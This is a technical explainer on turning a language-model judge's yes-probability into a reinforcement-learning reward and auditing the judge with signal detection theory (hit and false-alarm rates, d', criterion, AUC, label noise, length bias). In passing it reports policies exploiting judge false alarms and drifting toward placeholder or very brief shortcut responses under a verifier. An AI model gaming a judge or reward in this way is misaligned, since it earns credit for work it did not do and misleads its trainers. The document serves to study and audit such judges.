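# Separating discrimination from response bias when a model judge's yes-probability is the reward

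## How a model judge's yes-probability becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses to prompts and receives a score for each one. This score is the reward, and training updates the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

For some tasks a program can compute the reward, by checking a sum against an answer key or running code against tests. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematical exam questions, and 45.4% of those in a broader mix of subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. No rule can check an essay or a piece of medical advice. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, which reads the prompt and the response and answers a yes/no question about them, such as whether the answer is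 correct. The judge usually stays frozen while the policy learns.

A judge could also write out a mark from 0 to 100, but models are often bad at this. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared written scores with the probability a model gave to the word "True". They used videos of robots completing a task, where a good score should rise as the video goes on. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the rank correlation with the true order of the frames was 0.316 for the written scores and 0.942 for the probabilities. The gap may not be due only to how the score was obtained, because the written-score method also shuffles the frames, and with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro the written scores did better. Still, the Qwen result is a fair illustration of why people look at the probability behind a judge's answer.

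### Reading the probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is $e^{z_t}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. To score a response, the training program puts the yes/no question at the end of the judge's input and looks at the probabilities for the very next token. Most of the probability should sit on "Yes" and "No", though some always goes elsewhere, and the usual practice is to divide that remainder out:

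$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The yes-probability $p$ is the judge's probability of "Yes" divided by its combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the judge gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.40 to everything else, then $p$ is 0.75. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to get scores from an ordinary language model without extra training, and *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025) uses it to reward an image generator. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio, so $p$ depends only on the two logits, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})})$.

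Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability of "True" without normalizing it against the probability of "False". This hardly matters for a judge fine-tuned to answer with one of those two words, but it might for an untuned judge, since a response can lose reward merely because the judge was likely to begin its answer with a word other than "True" or "False".

In any pipeline, it is worth checking what "yes" means and whether the judge reasons before it answers. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) train policies to be safe using a judge that answers whether a response helps cause harm. Their reward is therefore $1 - p$, and a judge biased toward yes gives lower rewards. From here on, "yes" means "this response is good". If the judge reasons before it answers, $p$ depends on the reasoning it generates, so scoring the same response again can give a different $p$.

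### Three rewards from one number

The simplest reward is $p$ itself. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use it in *RewardDance* to train image and video generators. The judge sees two images, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other.

A common alternative is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", or the gap between the two logits. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it. The log-odds has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the ends of the scale. Raising $p$ by 0.09 adds 0.36 to the log-odds when $p$ starts at 0.50, but 2.40 when it starts at 0.90. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains a good deal by turning a confident yes into a near-certain one. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses the plain logarithm of $p$, an intermediate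 option that penalizes very low probabilities severely but flattens out near the top.

The third reward is a verdict, equal to 1 if $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it discards how far $p$ is from 0.5. Su and colleagues define both a binary reward and a probability reward, with the labels 1 and 0 in place of "Yes" and "No", but their binary reward is a token sampled from the judge. A response with $p = 0.7$ therefore earns 1 about 70% of the time, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would always give it 1. The threshold can also differ from 0.5. In robotics, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, accept a recorded attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, and they point out that changing this threshold makes the judge more or less conservative.

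### Where the practice came from

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to people's comparisons between responses. Lee and colleagues recount that, from 2022 onwards, AI feedback replaced some of the human labels with a model's judgments. Using the probability of a single word as the score owes much to work on generative verifiers. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and ranked candidate solutions by the probability of "Yes". They preferred the probability to the word itself because it includes the judge's confidence. In a variant where the model wrote out its reasoning first, they averaged the probability over 32 chains of reasoning. Picking the top-ranked candidate then raised accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 73% to 93.4%.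 They used these scores only to choose among existing answers, not to train a policy.

Within about a year, researchers were using the same number to train policies. *SoliReward* (2025) lists it as one of the three main ways to get a score from a reward model for images or video. For text, Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-32B using a judge's log-odds as the reward. The judge checks one stated principle at a time, such as clarity. This training raised Qwen3-32B's score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with a conventional reward model built on similar data raised it to 47.5.

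In the autumn of 2026, companies began to sell decision models, which are built only to return a probability for a yes/no question, with no written answer. TypeSafe's Jev was the first public one, and OpenAI and Perplexity followed with their own. These models are cheap enough to score every response in a training run. Lee and colleagues paid Jev's provider between 1.6 and 2.2 dollars for a run of 76,800 responses. Liu and colleagues had Jev score each action of a small policy that was learning household tasks in a text-based simulator. The policy's success rate was 82.9% when those scores were added to the ordinary reward for finishing the task, and 72.8% without them.

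### One step of group-relative training

Many of these projects use group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). One step goes as follows. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, usually between four and eight. The judge scores each of them. The training program then works out how far each reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average, and this difference is the response's advantage. In the standard form, which *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) sets out, it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

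$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one step can change the policy. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of prompts.

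Suppose the policy writes four responses and the judge gives them yes-probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. The three rewards lead to quite different lessons:

| Yes-probability | Log-odds | Verdict at 0.5 | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-odds | Advantage, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 | +1.30 | +1.51 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 1 | +0.56 | +0.26 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | −0.56 | −0.66 | 0 |
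| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 | −1.30 | −1.11 | 0 |

If the reward is the verdict, the judge accepts all four responses, so every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. If the reward is the probability, the update makes the lowest-scoring response less likely, even though the judge would have accepted it, because the other three scored higher. The log-odds favours the top response more strongly and gives the second-highest response less than half the advantage it had with the probability.

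The empty column is a problem in practice. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both kinds of reward from the same judge, using eight responses per prompt. With the verdict as the reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards and so no signal. With the probability, the share was still surprisingly high at 70–75%, presumably because the judge gave all eight responses the same extreme score.

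Whether to divide by the standard deviation is a separate choice, and it matters more for probabilities than for verdicts. Among the groups that had a signal early in those runs, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 with the verdict and only 0.06 with the probability. Division removes that difference, so a group whose responses got nearly identical scores moves the policy as much as a group whose responses got very different scores. Liu and colleagues divide the rewards for finishing the task but only subtract the mean from the judge's scores, so a group with nearly identical scores gets only a small adjustment.

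In either form, a constant that the judge adds to every reward in the group cancels out, which removes the effect of some kinds of leniency but not others.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A lenient judge is like a medical test with a low cut-off. Suppose a disease raises the level of some substance in the blood. Healthy people average 100 units and sick people 115, and readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no cut-off will sort everyone correctly, but the clinic has to choose one. If it calls every reading above 102 positive, it will flag about 90% of sick people and 42% of healthy people. If it raises the cut-off to 113, it will flag about 58% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Raising the cut-off changes how much evidence the clinic requires before it says yes, but the blood test is exactly as informative as before.

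Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these two things. Psychologists began using it in the 1950s to study people's answers in yes/no tasks, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) apply it to language models. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of sick people the test flags, and the false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of healthy people it flags. The test's discrimination is the distance between the two curves relative to their spread. Its criterion is the position of the cut-off, which is lenient when low and strict when high. A more lenient criterion raises both $H$ and $F$, so a high hit rate alone is no evidence of a good test.

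For a judge, the good responses correspond to the sick patients. The evidence is whatever in the response and the judge's weights makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No", and the log-odds is a natural measure of it. A yes is a hit if the response is good and a false alarm if it is bad. Counting hits and false alarms requires a truth label for each response from an answer key, a test or an expert, independent of the judge.

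Guo and colleagues labelled 40 robot recordings by hand and asked their judge for a direct yes or no on each. It accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, which makes $H$ about 0.68 and $F$ about 0.44. The judge accepted 23 recordings in total, close to the 22 that had succeeded, but only because its 8 false alarms roughly offset its 7 misses. About a third of the recordings it accepted were failures. This is why the team switched to the cut at 0.8, which they report substantially reduced the false alarms. However, a stricter cut can never add hits and will usually lose some.

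### Two judges with one batch

Take two judges. Judge A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Judge B has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Both score the same batch of 200 responses, of which 100 are good:

| | Yes to good responses | Yes to bad responses | Yes in total | Mean yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 0.65 |
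| Judge B | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 200 | 0.35 |

If the reward is the verdict, the mean reward is the mean yes-rate, so the policy looks nearly twice as good under judge A. But both judges scored the same responses, and a later section shows that they discriminate equally well. Judge A is more lenient, which is much like using the clinic's blood test with a different cut-off.

In general, if a share $g$ of the responses is good, the mean yes-rate is $gH + (1-g)F$. A policy that writes only good responses gets an average reward of 0.60 from judge B, which is less than judge A gives the half-good batch. A policy that writes only bad responses still gets 0.40 from judge A. When the probability is the reward, the mean also depends on the judge's confidence, so it is not exactly the yes-rate, but it still mixes response quality with judge leniency.

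Response bias is harder to anticipate with a single judge over a training run than when comparing two judges, because the policy's responses change and the judge's readiness to say yes may change with them. Suppose the mean reward from judge B climbs from 0.35 to 0.45. The share of good responses could have risen from 50% to 70%. Or the share could have stayed at 50% while something in the new responses made the judge more lenient, raising its hit rate to 0.73 and its false-alarm rate to 0.17 with no change in discrimination. The reward curve would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish better responses from a more lenient judge.

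## Choosing the responses and labels to test a judge on

An auditor needs a test set of responses with truth labels to tell whether responses have improved or the judge has become more lenient. But $H$ and $F$ describe a judge on one set of responses, under one definition of "good". Changing the set or the definition can change the result completely.

### What "good" means

Suppose a judge outputs yes for a maths solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, points out that the designer has to decide whether this is an error. The yes is a hit if the reward is for correct answers, but a false alarm if it is for valid reasoning.

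Such solutions are common on hard problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product to estimate the primes' size, then tried nearby primes until the product matched, without using the number theory the problem was meant to test. Across frontier models, the paper's detector flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers as such shortcuts. The true shares are probably higher, since the detector caught only 61% of the shortcuts human experts identified.

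The label "valid reasoning" also needs a rule for mistakes that the model corrects on its own. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 solutions had a correct final answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The test set has either 24 bad responses or two, depending on the rule.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, show how much hangs on the definition. They took 720 correct maths solutions and damaged the reasoning and the final answer separately, using simple text edits. Three judges, whose instructions were to check the reasoning, accepted these shares:

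| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash has a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.18 on the plain wrong answers if "good" means a correct final answer. If "good" means valid reasoning, its false-alarm rate on the mid-solution edits is also 0.93, so it doesn't discriminate at all. Nobody checked by hand whether later steps depended on the edited numbers, so some of the edits may have been harmless. That would less easily explain the last row, which contains more damage than the row above it, yet two of the three judges accepted it more often.

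When the reward is a rubric, each rubric item can have its own label. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Where an answer lacked an item, Zhu often added a sentence of similar length on the same sub-topic, so the judge couldn't rely on the topic alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, which inflated the average answer's score by about half an item.

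If the judge gives reasons, the auditor must also decide whether to count rejections made for reasons other than the flaw being tested. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on an outdated technical standard. Claude objected to 19 of 48 up-to-date answers, but never said they were outdated. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 40% if every objection counts and zero if only objections about outdated standards count.

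### Where the truth label comes from

Zhu and Taşaltı and colleagues knew the correct labels because they created the errors themselves. Responses from a real policy have to be labeled using an answer key, a set of tests, a formal checker or an expert, and these sources also have errors.

Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error, passing faulty programs. A second language model is a risky source of labels for reasoning. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution skipped a rule that its conclusion needed. The formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule.

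Inspecting the cases where the judge and the label disagree can reveal faulty labels. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 127 such cases and attributed about 87 to an over-strict checker or a defective answer key, and only about 40 to the judge. Nearly all the disagreements came from problems whose answers can take many forms. Competition problems with whole-number answers produced two disagreements in 299 cases.

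*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a workable way to settle disputed answers. Two people labelled each of 200 such answers "Equivalent", "Not Equivalent" or "I don't know", and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. Discarding the rest removes noise but probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

### What label errors do to the result

Take a judge with a true hit rate of 0.80 and a true false-alarm rate of 0.20. By the formulas in the next section, its discrimination $d'$ is 1.68 and its criterion $c$ is 0, which is neutral. Now suppose that 10% of the responses labelled wrong are in fact right. The judge says yes to 80% of those and to 20% of the others, so the observed false-alarm rate is

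$$F_{\text{obs}} = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.26$$

The observed $d'$ drops to 1.48 and $c$ to about −0.10, so errors in the answer key alone make the judge look less discriminating and slightly lenient. If the mislabelled share were 38.5%, as in the audit, $F_{\text{obs}}$ would be 0.43, $d'$ would be 1.02 and $c$ would be −0.33. Errors among the responses labelled right shift $c$ in the opposite direction. If 10% of those responses are really wrong, the observed hit rate is 0.74 and the neutral judge looks strict, with $c$ at about +0.10.

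This arithmetic assumes that the judge accepts right answers mislabelled as wrong as often as it accepts other right answers. It may not, so *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates a best and a worst case. Suppose ten of 100 responses labelled wrong are actually right. $F_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.28 if the judge accepts all ten and 0.18 if it rejects them all. In the second case the judge looks better than it is, which is a real risk when the labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

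Label errors also distort the test more as the policy improves. If 500 of 1,000 responses are right, a checker that rejects 10% of right responses and never passes a wrong one labels 550 as wrong, and 50 of those 550 (9%) are mislabelled. If 900 are right, it labels 190 as wrong, and 90 of those 190 (47%) are mislabelled. An unchanged judge would therefore seem to grow more lenient during training, because a larger share of the responses labelled wrong would actually be right.

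### Whose responses to use

A judge's real false-alarm rate also depends on which model wrote the bad responses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning, and then judge the solutions without the answer key. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The judges saw eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible, and wrote their reasoning before giving a verdict.

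Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of the wrong ones written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This rise in the false-alarm rate appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every judge, while hit rates rose only mildly with the strength of the model that wrote the solutions.

Strong models fail on harder problems, which alone could have produced this result. To rule that out, Zhou and colleagues counted false alarms only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per model from each. However, a problem with a faulty answer key easily passes this filter. The team rechecked apparent failures with other programs and two language models, but those checks used the same key. Mislabelling is still unlikely to explain most of the drop, because at least three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers would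 have to be right for the true rejection rate to have stayed at 0.68.

Their explanation is that weak models make errors that are easy to see, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never stating an answer. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. Judges trained to reason at length also rejected fewer errors from stronger models, though the drop looks smaller.

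A policy should get stronger as it trains. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so their numbers don't transfer directly to training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed responses understate how often a policy will produce false alarms it can exploit, but they note that nobody has measured this directly during training.

The style of the responses can change too. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model to follow instructions that a program could check. Shortcut responses, such as very brief text or placeholders, grew from 4.5% to 40.1% of its output. A test set drawn from the starting model would have contained few of these shortcut responses, which mattered most by the end of training.

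The test responses should therefore come from the current policy, sampled with the settings used in training. Testing on a batch from a stronger model is an easy way to preview the errors to expect later in training. The test also needs repeating as training goes on, which a later section covers.

### The mix, and several responses per prompt

The proportion of good and bad responses in the test set doesn't bias $H$ or $F$, because each is calculated from only one kind of response. An even split is a sensible default. A policy that solves 95% of its problems produces only five bad responses per hundred, so the auditor has to sample more responses and keep the failures. The mean yes-rate does depend on the proportion, so the auditor should measure it on the policy's natural mix.

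Choosing responses by the judge's own verdict biases both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Judge A, with $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.40$, said yes to 130 of 200 responses and no to 70. Suppose an auditor labels 50 responses from each group. On average, the sample will give a hit rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, so judge A will look stricter than it is. Counting each labelled response as 2.6 responses (130/50) if the judge said yes and 1.4 (70/50) if it said no recovers the true rates. This correction can't be applied to a set made up only of disputed cases, like the 200 disputed cases described earlier, because it contains none of the cases on which the judge and the checker agreed.

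For group-relative training, the test set should contain several responses per prompt, some good and some bad. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Picking its top-scored response for each prompt achieved 21% of a perfect judge's gain over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good responses, and group-relative training subtracts those differences between prompts. Landesberg studied only the choice among finished responses and did not train a model.

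A useful check is to measure how often the good response gets a higher yes-probability than a bad response to the same prompt. Responses that share a prompt are not independent evidence, so Landesberg resamples whole prompts when calculating the uncertainty.

### Matching for length

Many judges favour long responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. If the good responses in a test set are longer, a judge that scores only length will seem to discriminate good from bad.

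*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for a related feature: how informative an answer seems. In the original test set, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and judges scored above 65%. After the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was the wrong choice in half of those left, the same judges did only slightly better than chance.

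One precaution is to balance length over the whole set, as in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), where the better response is the longer one in 49.35% of pairs. A stricter precaution is to match length within each pair, for example by allowing a difference of at most 20 words and 25%. But a matched set leaves out many of the responses the policy writes. It is better to keep both a natural set, to measure the rates the policy will face, and a matched set, to measure how much of the judge's discrimination remains when the lengths are similar.

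### Null items and the "dark current" study

A null item is a test case in which neither response is better. In the simplest kind, the judge sees the same response twice and should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between duplicates "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark.

The study used 102 rows from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, taking 17 from each of its six categories. In one test, the judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy. In the other, it compared the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length, chosen by the matching rule above, and saw each pair once in each order. The judge could answer A, B or tie. The neutral wording asked which response was better. The strict wording told the judge to choose a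 response only if it had a material advantage, and to answer tie if the evidence was insufficient.

The team set two pass marks in advance. The judge's rate of preferring one duplicate over the other had to be demonstrably below 5%. Its success rate at picking the preferred answer (the "utility"), with ties counted as failures, had to have a lower confidence bound of at least 0.75.

| Judge and wording | Preferences between duplicates | Right | Tie | Wrong | Utility (lower bound) |
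|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.824 (0.779) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.588 (0.539) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0.873 (0.833) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.794 (0.745) |

All four combinations passed the duplicate test, but both strict ones missed the utility mark, though Qwen3.6 missed it only barely. One strict response from Qwen2.5 was invalid. Passing the duplicate test is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a judge that always answered "tie" would also pass.

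For Qwen2.5, the effect of the strict wording looks much like that of a stricter criterion. Ties rose from 1 to 67, and when the judge did choose, it was right 88% of the time instead of 83%. However, most of the lost successes came when the preferred answer was in one position, which a change of threshold alone wouldn't explain. For Qwen3.6, wrong choices increased along with ties, so its discrimination may also have suffered. Usami and colleagues decline to say whether the threshold moved in either case.

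Two other judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, did not repeat the failure under strict wording when tested on the same rows. Both passed the utility mark with both wordings. With the neutral wording, though, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers twice in 102 trials, which was too often to show that its true rate of such preferences was below 5%. The results apply only to a particular judge with a particular prompt, so an auditor who changes either has to run the test again.

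Exact duplicates suit judges that compare two responses. A judge that scores one response at a time should return the same yes-probability for the same text, apart from any randomness in its reasoning, so a duplicate reveals little about it. Two different responses of equal quality make a better null item, if the auditor can establish that they are equal. Usami and colleagues established this for code by writing 96 pairs of programs that differed in their text and running both programs in each pair on every permitted input. Three judges called all 96 pairs ties under both wordings.

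Finally, the team tested a Qwen3.5 judge on 485 new rows. It passed both marks with both wordings, and under the strict wording it picked the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons. But in the category for following precise instructions, it picked the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). A policy trained mainly on such prompts would get its rewards from a judge much less accurate than the overall 80%, so the test set needs enough responses in each category for the auditor to report the categories separately.

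## Computing discrimination and criterion

An auditor who has truth labels can count a judge's hits and false alarms. Two short formulas convert these counts into a measure of discrimination and a measure of leniency. The auditor can then use the judge's full yes-probabilities to check the assumptions behind both.

### From two rates to two numbers

In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the judge's evidence follows two bell curves of the same width, one for bad responses and one further to the right for good responses. The hit rate $H$ is the share of good responses whose evidence is above the judge's threshold, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the same share for bad responses.

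The function $z$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns these shares back into distances. The value $z(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share $p$ of the bell curve below it. So $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in R.

Put the centre of the bad curve at 0, the centre of the good curve at $d'$ and the threshold at $k$. If a share $H$ of the good curve lies above the threshold, the threshold must lie $z(H)$ below that curve's centre, so $z(H) = d' - k$. By the same reasoning, $z(F) = -k$. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold and leaves the discrimination:

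$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, $k - d'/2$, which works out as:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

In the clinic's blood test, the cut-off of 102 units lies 1.3 standard deviations below the average sick person and 0.2 above the average healthy one. That gives $d' = 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5$ and $c = -0.55$. Moving the cut-off to 113 leaves $d'$ at 1.5 but changes $c$ to +0.55.

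The two judges work out in the same way:

| | $H$ | $F$ | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | +0.51 |

Judges A and B have identical discrimination, but judge A's threshold is half a standard deviation to the lenient side of the midpoint and judge B's is half a standard deviation to the strict side.

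If "yes" means "this response contains an error", $d'$ stays the same but $c$ changes sign, so comparing a paper's criteria with one's own requires knowing which convention the paper uses. Some papers report $\ln \beta$ instead of $c$. With curves of equal width, $\ln \beta$ is $c$ times $d'$.

$c$ is measured in standard deviations of the judge's evidence, not in log-odds, and the standard deviation differs a lot between models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and recorded the log-odds of the two answers. Among texts of the same kind, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. Adding 1 to every log-odds would shift $c$ by roughly 2 to 5 in the base models and 0.3 to 1.6 in the post-trained ones.

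### Rates of zero or one

If a judge accepts all 100 good responses, $H$ is 1, $z(H)$ is infinite and $d'$ has no value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections):

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{good responses} + 1} \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{bad responses} + 1}$$

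Suppose a judge accepts all 100 good responses and 20 of 100 bad ones. The log-linear rule corrects these rates to 0.995 and 0.203, which gives a $d'$ of 3.41. An older rule changes only the extreme rate, by $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of responses in that class, and gives 3.42. Hautus (1995) compared the two rules by simulation in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*. The log-linear rule applies to all counts, so an auditor comparing several judges corrects them all in the same way.

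Neither rule can make up for missing data. If the judge had accepted 20 of 20 good responses and 4 of 20 bad ones, the rates would have been the same, but the corrected $d'$ would have been 2.77 instead of 3.41. When a rate is 0 or 1, the size of the test set largely determines the corrected $d'$, so a larger or harder test set is the better remedy.

### Standard errors

The uncertainty in $z(H)$ comes from the sampling noise in $H$, magnified where the bell curve is thin. If $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and the test has $n_g$ good responses and $n_b$ bad ones, then approximately:

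$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_g\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_b\,\varphi(z(F))^2}} \qquad SE(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,SE(d')$$

For a judge with $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.20$, tested on 100 responses of each kind, each term under the root is about 0.0204, so the standard error is about 0.20 for $d'$ and 0.10 for $c$. The 95% interval for $d'$ runs from 1.29 to 2.08, a range that includes both a fairly weak judge and a good one. Judge A's standard errors are slightly larger, at 0.21 and 0.11.

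If judge A's $d'$ falls by 0.3 between two stages of training, an auditor needs about 800 good and 800 bad responses at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The formula assumes independent responses, so a test set with several responses per prompt calls for Landesberg's method of resampling whole prompts. When two judges score the same responses, the auditor should resample the responses and recompute the difference between the judges each time.

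The standard error of $c$ is half that of $d'$ because the samples of good and bad responses are independent, which gives the sum and difference of $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ the same standard error, and $c$ is half the sum. A study can therefore detect a shift in the criterion and miss an equally large shift in discrimination. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check maths solutions, either in a fresh conversation or after the model had already checked and repaired a different solution. The criterion moved in the same direction in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, and 13 of the shifts survived a correction for multiple testing. None of the changes in $d'$ did, but 13 of the 15 were positive. The researchers conclude only that any gain in discrimination was too small for their test to detect.

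### Using the full scores

A verdict uses one threshold, usually a yes-probability of 0.5. We can also apply every other threshold to the same yes-probabilities, and the ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one.

Suppose a judge gives four good responses yes-probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and four bad ones 0.80, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. With the threshold above 0.95, the judge accepts nothing, so $H$ and $F$ are both 0 and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls past each score, the curve moves up a step if the response is good, adding a quarter to $H$, or right a step if it is bad, adding a quarter to $F$. The path is up, up, right, up, right, up, right, right, ending in the top right corner.

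AUC is the area under this staircase. The square divides into 16 equal cells, one for each pairing of a good response with a bad one. A cell lies under the staircase exactly when the good response scored higher than the bad one, because the threshold then passed the good response first. This is true of 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUC is 13/16, or 0.8125.

AUC is therefore the chance that a random good response outscores a random bad one. It is also the judge's accuracy in a two-way forced choice, where someone takes one good and one bad response and picks whichever has the higher score. A tie counts as half. The threshold plays no part in this choice, because only the order of the two scores matters. In symbols, if $S_g$ and $S_b$ are the scores of a random good and a random bad response:

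$$\text{AUC} = P(S_g > S_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_g = S_b)$$

When the two bell curves have equal width, the difference between the two pieces of evidence has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges A and B, AUC is $\Phi(1.085)$, or 0.86.

Solving the formula for $d'$ gives $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$, which is useful when a judge answers yes to nearly everything. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 main conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its verdicts held almost no information, but its log-odds were still informative. In some conditions, the log-odds ranked the texts backwards. The post-trained Qwen3-8B, for example, had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. Response bias cannot produce this, because it shifts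 all the scores together without changing their order.

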